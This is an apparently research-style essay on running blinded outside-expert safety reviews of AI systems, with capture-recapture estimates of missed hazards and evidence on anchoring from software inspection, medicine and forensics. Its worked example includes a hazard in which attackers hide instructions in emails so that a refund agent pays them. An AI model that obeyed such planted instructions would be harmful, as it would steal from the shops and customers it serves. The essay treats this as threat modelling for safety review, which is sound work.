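*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) shows that if two inspectors check many similar items, an analyst can estimate the defect rate from how their counts rise and fall together, without knowing how many defects both found. But in simulations with 100 items, an average of 10 defects per item, and inspectors who found 40% and 70% of them, the simpler of the paper's two estimates still had a standard deviation of about 2.5. A safety team usually has only one system and one pair of lists.

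They also mention serial inspection, in which someone removes the first inspector's finds before the second inspector starts. Asking experts only for additions is similar. To estimate the total number of hazards from those additions, the team would have to assume how well the experts search compared with the team. If the team finds 40 hazards and the experts, searching at the same rate, add eight, the estimated total is 50, with two still missing. If reading the list halves the experts' rate, the estimate is about 67, with about 19 missing. The fault tree experiments give reason to suspect that reading a list makes the search worse, but nobody knows by how much.

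The team can still ask for additions after the experts have submitted their own lists. It should record these separately and leave them out of the overlap calculation.

### How well the method worked in software inspection

In a software inspection, several people independently read a document or program and list its defects. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many defects inspectors missed. The method is easier to test in software inspections than in safety reviews, because researchers can use documents whose defects they already know.

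*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used inspections by software professionals at a NASA centre. They inspected eight documents, counting revised versions separately, each with 15 to 29 known defects and six to eight inspectors. The researchers combined the inspectors' lists to simulate every possible team of two or more, and compared the estimated number of defects for each team with the true number.

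The formula's median error was −45% with two inspectors. With three, it was −34%, and the best of the more reliable alternatives still had an error of −28%. Briand and colleagues concluded that estimates from fewer than four inspectors were too inaccurate to use. For four or more, they recommended the jackknife, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. With k inspectors, its simplest form takes the number of different defects found and adds (k − 1)/k times the number found by only one inspector.

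If the estimate of 60 in the hazard example were 45% too low, the true total would be about 109, and 59 hazards would be missing instead of 10. Nobody knows whether estimates from hazard lists have errors of this size, but they are likely to be too low whenever some hazards are much harder to find than others.

Scaling the estimate up to compensate didn't work in the NASA data. Briand and colleagues corrected the estimates for each document using the typical error on the others. This improved the median error, but with two inspectors it roughly tripled the variance of the simple formula's estimates. The correction was too small for some documents and too large for others.

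El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated 1,000 two-person inspections under each of 48 conditions. Each condition had 30 defects, and the conditions varied in how hard the defects were to find and how capable the inspectors were. The median error of Chapman's estimate of the total number of defects ranged from zero, when both inspectors were good and every defect was easy to find, to −93%, when they missed nearly every defect.

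The simulations also tested whether the estimate would lead to a sensible decision. Suppose a company wants a second inspection whenever the first has found less than 57% of the defects. In most conditions, following Chapman's estimate was better than never inspecting again, but it often led to the right decision less than 70% of the time. In one condition, 20 of the 30 defects were hard to find, and two equally capable inspectors found about 41% of the total. A second inspection was needed, but the estimate led to that decision in only 1.9% of the simulations because the inspectors had mostly found the same easy defects.

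Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the estimates tend to be too low because software development does not fully meet the assumptions. But *Evaluation of capture-recapture models*, which used defects that arose naturally in a course project, found that estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two.

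The most accurate predictions come from crowdtesting, in which a company pays many people online to look for bugs. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) analysed 46,434 reports from 218 tasks. During the second half of a task, the median error in predicting the total number of bugs was below 3%. But the study compared its predictions with the number of bugs the testers had reported by the end, so a bug that the whole crowd missed did not count as an error.

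A large estimate of missing hazards gives a safety team good reason to search again, provided the two lists have the same scope, but a small estimate is only weak evidence that few hazards are missing. The NASA results also support keeping each expert's list separate instead of merging them immediately, so the team and three blinded experts would provide four lists.

### Two AI audits with known faults

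In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested automated auditors on work with known faults. In one experiment, a conventional program and a language model each checked 140 faulty data items. The program, which followed rules from the data's documentation, flagged 92, and the model flagged 65. Both flagged 45 of the same items, so together they flagged 112.

Dong did not estimate a total, but the formula gives 92 × 65 / 45, or about 133, which is only 5% below the true number. The error is larger for the number that matters most, the faulty items that neither checker found. The estimate implies 21 of these, but there are 28. The formula may have worked fairly well here because the two checkers worked so differently. The counts are measured, but Dong inserted the faults, and neither checker was a human expert.

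Another of Dong's experiments used 110 short programs that passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. Language models from three families read each program 20 times in total but never found the defect in 57 of them. For 44 of those, two AI raters judged that the written specification did not settle what the program should do. Blinded experts may similarly all miss some hazards because the team's briefing leaves out a fact they need, and adding more experts with the same briefing wouldn't help much.

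Dong also shows why counting new finds is not enough. Eight readings by one model caught 30% of the defective programs and wrongly flagged 16% of the correct ones. The 20 readings across three model families caught 48% of the defective programs but wrongly flagged 36% of the correct ones. Likewise, a panel that names more new hazards may be better at finding them or just more willing to object.

### Deciding whether two descriptions name the same hazard

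Counting the overlap requires deciding whether the experts' "agent emails private files to the wrong person" is the same hazard as the team's "data leakage". In the NASA inspections, inspectors found the same defect in different places and described it differently, so two people removed duplicates from the lists.

A few such decisions can change the result substantially. The blinded example has 20 true matches. If the person comparing the lists fails to recognise three of them, the overlap falls to 17 and about 18 hazards seem to be missing. If that person wrongly accepts three extra matches, the overlap rises to 23 and only about 5 seem to be missing.

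Software can suggest matches. Berenberg and Bagrow compared three collections of short descriptions of causes and effects, such as "virus causes sickness". They turned each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and treated two descriptions as the same if their similarity was above 0.95. From the overlap, they estimated that people's shared understanding of the world includes about 293,000 causes and effects, and that the collections contained about 6% of them. The total comes from a model, and nobody can check it.

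When applied to hazard lists, their procedure can merge quite different hazards into one item. If description A matches B, and B matches C, it groups all three even if A and C don't match. For example, "agent leaks customer data" could match "attacker tricks agent into leaking data", which could match "attacker tricks agent into sending money". The list would then count a privacy failure and a theft as one hazard. Berenberg and Bagrow mention a stricter rule that would prevent this by requiring every pair in a group to match.

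A safety team could describe each hazard by its cause, the steps that lead to harm, and the harm itself, and count two items as the same only if all three match. The team should write this rule before it sees the experts' list. It should also split broad items on both lists to the same level of detail, because a vague entry such as "misuse" could otherwise match many of the experts' items. Two people can then match the lists independently, and the team can report the estimate under each set of matches.

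### Separating new from true and important

Some of the experts' ten new hazards may be impossible. If five are, the experts have 25 valid hazards, 20 of which were already on the team's list. The novelty share then falls from 33% to 20%, the estimated total falls from 60 to 50, and the estimated number missing from both lists falls from 10 to about 5. The team's list needs the same check, because invalid items on it also distort the estimate.

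The judges who rate the items shouldn't know who proposed them, so that nobody dismisses a hazard merely because it came from an outsider. An assistant can rewrite both lists in the same format and style, remove duplicates and shuffle the items. Ideally, the judges wrote neither list and haven't read the team's verdict. They still need enough information about the system to tell whether a hazard is possible. Where it is safe, trying to reproduce the failure is better than voting on it.

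Even careful judges can reject a real hazard. When Dong examined the auditor's apparent false alarms on supposedly clean data and reports, some had identified real defects that Dong had introduced by accident. The team should therefore keep a record of the rejected hazards and the reasons for rejecting them.

Judges should rate importance separately from validity, because capture-recapture counts a minor nuisance and a catastrophe equally. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, make a related point about software, where ten defects behind an obscure menu may affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen. They therefore estimate the chance that the next user will meet an unseen defect, rather than the number of defects. The estimate is s/n, where n is the number of encounters with defects that users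 have reported and s is the number of defects reported only once.

On average, s/n is at least as high as the true chance, but it can be too low in a particular sample. In one simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of the samples. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas tested the method only on artificial data, because real bug archives rarely record how many users encountered each defect.

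A team could calculate the same ratio for its experts. If ten blinded experts make 120 entries and 12 hazards appear on only one expert's list, the ratio is 10%. This roughly estimates how often another similar expert's entries would be new, not the chance that a user will come to harm. Copying would also distort the ratio. If each expert added 20 items copied from the team's report, the same 12 hazards would be among 320 entries, and the ratio would fall below 4% even though nobody had searched further.

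The team can also repeat the capture-recapture calculation for serious hazards alone, but the numbers get very small. Suppose the team lists 12 serious hazards and the experts list 9, with 6 in common. The estimated total is 18, so 3 seem to be missing from both lists, with a standard error of about 4.5. The team will probably learn more from investigating the three serious hazards that only the experts named than from this estimate.

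## What to withhold, from whom and until when

The number of new hazards that outside experts name depends partly on what the team has already shown them. The six cases differ widely in what the experts could see and in how well anyone measured its effect.

| Case | Hidden from the experts | What they still knew | What changed | Cost | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | Some causes, missing from a list | The other causes, and a warning that the list was incomplete | People gave the missing causes far too little probability | Unknown, because nobody worked without a list | Good evidence that lists matter, from small experiments |
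| Breast screening | The first reader's decision | The same images | Second readers disputed more recalls | More false alarms in the Netherlands, but fewer in England, where an arbiter settled disagreements | Very large samples with known outcomes, but no random assignment |
| Forensic laboratories | The first examiner's conclusion, or the story of the case | The physical evidence | Examiners disagreed far more often in blind firearms checks | More disputes to resolve | Many small experiments, and one field study without known answers |
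| AI risk panels | Other experts' first answers | The team's baselines, risk lists or scenarios | Unknown, because everyone had the same frame | An extra round of private answers | No comparison group |
| AI red teaming | Varied with the brief | The system, and often a list of targets | Unknown, because nobody compared briefs | Time spent searching without hints | One blinded exercise with known answers, but no informed team |
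| METR's reviews | Almost nothing | Anthropic's argument and rating, and confidential data | METR accepted every rating but disputed much of the support | Nobody can tell how far the ratings influenced METR | Detailed records, but no blinded reviewers |

Researchers have measured an effect only in the first three cases, none of which comes from AI evaluation.

### A verdict and a list cause different problems

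Seeing a verdict mainly makes experts agree with it more often, as the English second readers did with recalls. A list mainly makes them overlook what it leaves out, as the students did with the missing branches of the fault tree. The effects overlap somewhat, since people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car less likely to fail.

Overlooked hazards are harder to detect than agreement that comes from knowing another expert's conclusion. A laboratory can compare how often blind and non-blind examiners disagree, but it cannot count hazards that nobody names.

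Hiding a team's probabilities lets experts estimate freely, but if they see its list of fourteen hazards, they will probably search badly for a fifteenth. Sending only the verdict "low risk" leaves them free to search but gives them a reason to stop early. The team should therefore hide its list until the experts have written their own, and its estimates and verdict until they have made their own estimates.

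Asking experts to disregard what they have read is a poor substitute for withholding it. Dror argues that being aware of a bias does not stop it, and that trying to resist it can even strengthen it. Bojke and colleagues report only weak evidence that training reduces anchoring.

Experts can also learn the verdict indirectly. A facilitator who knows it may reveal it through a follow-up question, so someone who has not read the team's report should run the interviews. An AI assistant can cause the opposite problem by repeating the expert's own view. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 doctors diagnosed written cases with a system built on GPT-4 that was supposed to analyse each case independently. The system's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it had already received the doctor's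 answer, compared with 3% when it went first. The sample had only 58 cases and the model is now old, but a team that wants opinions from both an expert and a language model should get them separately.

### What blinding costs, and how to reduce it

Blinded experts can misread a question without noticing, because they have no worked answers to compare with their own. The team can catch many such mistakes by running a pilot in which two or three people who know the field, but not the team's conclusions, explain each question in their own words. The wording probably also needs work if one person's answers contradict each other, such as when they give a data leak a higher probability than "any privacy harm".

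Blinded experts also spend time rediscovering hazards the team already knows about. Some of this rediscovery is useful because capture-recapture needs the overlap. A limit of, say, half a day per expert keeps the time under control. In diagnosis, committing to an answer first adds little time. Cases in Everett's trial took ten to twelve minutes, and the doctors who followed the instructions took about a minute and a half longer per case when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis. Writing a hazard list from scratch would add much more time.

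False alarms rise when every objection leads to action, as in the Dutch screening programme. Judges who don't know who proposed a hazard can filter out false alarms, but they may also dismiss some real hazards. Many false alarms in a safety review will probably occur because experts lack facts, as when an expert wrongly believes that an agent can transfer money. A fact sheet prevents some of these. Experts should also be able to ask factual questions, and everyone on the panel should receive the answers.

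Experts may guess the team's view from its questions. Dror recommends asking a witness who watches security footage whether they recognise anyone, instead of whether they recognise a named suspect. Similarly, a team evaluating an AI agent can ask "What harm could this agent cause in its first year?" rather than "How likely is it to leak customer records?" After the experts have submitted their answers, the team can ask them to guess its verdict. If nearly all of them guess correctly and say that the questions revealed it, the brief was not neutral.

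A fact sheet needs the same care, because a team's factual statements often include its opinions:

| In the team's report | In the fact sheet |
|---|---|
| Email access is our main concern | The agent can read and send email without approval |
| Refund fraud is unlikely because the limits are low | The agent can issue refunds of up to $50 without approval |
| Twenty log excerpts that alarmed the team | Twenty logs picked at random |
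| Leaks were rare in testing | The results of every test, in alphabetical order |

Experts can guess at the evaluation team's worries from test results and descriptions of safeguards. They need this information to estimate probabilities, but not to start listing hazards, so the team can withhold it until they have submitted their lists.

### A protocol for a system about to be released

Suppose a company is about to release an agent that answers email and issues refunds for online shops. Its safety team has listed fourteen hazards and concluded that the risk is low. It recruits five outside experts, the minimum that Bojke and colleagues recommend, none of whom helped with the evaluation. The order of work resembles linear sequential unmasking in forensic laboratories:

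1. The team saves a dated copy of its list, estimates and verdict, so that nobody can later adjust them to fit the experts' answers.
2. A colleague who took no part in the evaluation writes a fact sheet on the agent's abilities, permissions and users.
3. Each expert works alone and lists hazards, describing the cause, the steps that lead to harm, and the harm itself.
4. The experts receive the test results and a description of the safeguards. They may add hazards, which the team records separately. They then estimate the probability of each hazard, starting with the lowest and highest values they find plausible.
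5. Someone outside the team locks these answers and keeps a dated copy.
6. The team releases its list without numbers, and the experts estimate any hazards they had missed. These estimates also go into the locked record, with a note that the experts had seen the list.
7. The team releases its estimates, verdict and reasoning. The experts may revise any answer but must give a reason for each change.
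8. The team publishes the first and revised answers side by side, with the reasons and its own original conclusions.

One hazard on both lists might be that attackers hide instructions in emails and trick the agent into paying them refunds. The team puts the chance of large losses from this in the first year at 2%. The experts' answers, which are invented, could look like this:

| Expert | First estimate | Revised estimate | Share of the way to 2% | Reason |
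|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 4% | 75% | Learned that refunds go only to the card that paid |
| B | 8% | 5% | 50% | Assumed the team knew the system better |
| C | 20% | 20% | 0% | Thought the tests left out persistent attackers |
| D | 12% | 7% | 50% | Had counted one kind of attack twice |
| E | 3% | 2% | 100% | Saw no reason to differ from the team |

The median falls from 10% to 5%. If the company published only the revised answers, the experts would seem fairly close to the team, and readers would not know that the experts' original median was five times the team's estimate.

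The reasons help a reader decide which answers to use. A learned a fact about refunds and D corrected a mistake, so their revised estimates are probably better. (That fact belonged on the fact sheet, and the team should now send it to all five experts.) B and E deferred to the team, so their first estimates are better evidence of what they think. The median is 7% with the revised answers from A and D and the first answers from the others. People don't always know why they changed their minds, so 7% is only a rough check, and the company should still report both medians.

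The team should also answer C's objection before release. It could run a longer test with attackers who keep adapting, and would learn more from that than from another round of estimates.

### Randomly assigning experts to briefs

The protocol records what each expert thought before and after seeing the team's conclusions. It can't show what that expert would have thought if they had seen the conclusions at the start. To measure that, a team would have to assign experts at random to blinded and informed briefs. Both groups would get the same fact sheet and questions, and the informed group would also get the team's conclusions.

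The team could then compare how many valid new hazards each group names, how often each agrees with the team, and how far its estimates are from the team's. With enough experts, four briefs would be better than two: facts only, facts with the list, facts with the verdict, and facts with both. Using four would show whether lists and verdicts cause different problems in AI safety reviews.

The team must know some of the answers in advance, because a difference between the groups would not show which was more accurate. It could plant a few faults in a test copy of the system, or leave a real hazard off the list it gives to the informed group. If blinded experts name that hazard much more often than informed experts do, the informed experts probably overlooked it because they relied on the list. The team should tell the informed experts that their list may be incomplete and reveal the omission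 afterwards.

Most single reviews are too small to detect the effect of copying. In the earlier copying example, blinded experts agreed that an item was a hazard 55% of the time, and experts who copied half the time agreed 77.5% of the time. A study with one question per expert would need about 65 experts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. No company is likely to recruit 130 specialists for one release, but thirteen reviews with ten experts each would provide that many. Asking each expert about several items would reduce the number needed, but only somewhat, because one expert's answers are not independent of each other.

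The groups would also have to stay separate, which is difficult in a small field where many specialists know each other. Paskov and colleagues describe remedies from trials of AI assistance, where people in the comparison group sometimes use AI anyway. Researchers can schedule the groups at different times and afterwards offer an "amnesty" in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. A safety team could ask blinded experts whether anyone had told them the team's conclusions, then analyse the results with and without those who say yes.

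### Whether committing first makes experts stubborn

An expert who has written down "10%" may defend that number when the team presents good reasons for 2%. *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012) provides the best evidence for this worry. In three studies, people used other people's opinions to estimate uncertain quantities. Those who could not form their own opinion beforehand made more accurate estimates, because no opinion of their own interfered. They were also less confident and unaware of their advantage.

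Specialists can be stubborn too. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings, with help from an AI tool. Eight of them recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, these eight changed their diagnosis only about 5% of the time. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists overall, so they probably should have changed their minds more often.

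That stubbornness also protected them from some bad advice. On findings where radiologists usually agree, those who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw its answer at the start. When the AI was right, those who committed first were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the others. With so few radiologists, these small differences could easily be due to chance.

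Other experts readily revise their first answers. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) made an independent estimate, then moved on average about halfway towards an AI's advice, whether or not it was better than their own estimate. In Everett's trial, doctors who answered first scored 82% after seeing the AI's analysis, and doctors who saw it at the start scored 85%. The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

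*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) tests most directly whether reviewers cling to their first scores. In a randomised experiment, 108 computer science researchers reviewed an invented paper. Half saw a chart that had frozen on a weak result, scored the paper, and then saw the full chart with a much stronger result. The others saw the full chart from the start. If the first group had clung to their scores, their revised scores should have been lower than the second group's. On a scale from 1 to 10, the first group's average rose from 5.5 to 5.9, close to the second group's 6.0. The first group's final scores for the quality of the evidence, which the chart affected most, were slightly higher than the second group's.

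The scores varied more than Liu and colleagues had expected, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Experts may also accept a corrected chart more easily than a safety team's verdict, because the chart is a fact and the verdict is an opinion.

The evidence doesn't support a general rule about how much people revise their estimates, or the claim that revising improves accuracy. In Bojke and colleagues' own experiments, people who revised their estimates after seeing a group's answers were no more or less accurate than those who did not.

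An expert's stubbornness damages only the final answer, and the team still has the first one. If the expert refuses to move from 10% and the team believes 2%, a decision-maker who trusts them equally can use the average, 6%. But if the expert never gave an independent first answer, the team can't recover one later.

### What experts already know, and what to tell them

Experts may have read the team's views before being invited. Anthropic publishes its risk reports, for example, so many AI safety specialists will know its main arguments. Other experts may look up what was withheld. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed reviewers at two computer science conferences that hide authors' names. More than a third of respondents admitted to searching online for a paper they were reviewing, which could easily have revealed who wrote it. The survey was anonymous, but some reviewers who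 had searched may still have been reluctant to admit it or to reply.

A team can ask experts not to search for its earlier reports until they have submitted their answers, and then ask what they had already read. It can also include specialists from outside AI safety, who are less likely to know those reports. Blinding is still useful when experts have read an old report, because they won't know the team's new hazards, estimates or verdict. But their agreement on older points is less independent, so the team should report how many of them had read its work.

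Withholding conclusions is not deception if the experts know about it. Before they agree to take part, the team should tell them that it has reached its own conclusions, why it is holding them back, and when it will reveal them. It should also explain what it will publish and confirm that their pay doesn't depend on agreeing with the team. None of this reveals whether the team thinks the system is safe. The team should never withhold information about risks to the experts themselves, such as disturbing material they may come across during testing.

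Liu and colleagues went further and falsely told participants that a technical error had frozen the chart. A university ethics board had approved the experiment, which would have failed if the participants had known its purpose. An ordinary safety review doesn't require deception, and experts who discover that a company lied to them may reasonably refuse to help again.

### When to show experts everything

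Informed review is better when the task is to find errors in an argument, because reviewers can't check reasoning they haven't read. In its 2025 review, METR objected that Anthropic had used Claude Opus 4's vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, as evidence that the model was unreliable at complex tasks, when METR thought the two had little to do with each other. A blinded expert could have written an excellent list of hazards without discovering this weak step. Even in an informed review, the team could withhold its overall rating and ask reviewers what rating the evidence supports.

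The answer to a question can also depend on confidential facts. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Blinded experts could in principle receive the same facts, but such facts often come in documents that also argue for a conclusion, and separating the facts from the argument takes time and the developer's cooperation. If only a few people can have access, they can at least record their own views before seeing the material.

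Experts should usually see everything when they are testing known safeguards, or when their answer will be the final decision and nobody will combine it with the team's. Everett's trial gives some support for the second case. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first, although the two groups' overall scores were similar. But the AI was very good at these cases, and a safety team can't assume its own conclusions are as reliable.

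Urgency can be another reason to withhold nothing. If an agent is already sending customers' files to strangers, the team should tell experts everything it knows and ask how to stop the leak. The team should not then count the experts' agreement as independent confirmation of its diagnosis, particularly since *Stuck on Suggestions* found signs that time pressure made pathologists rely more on the advice they saw.
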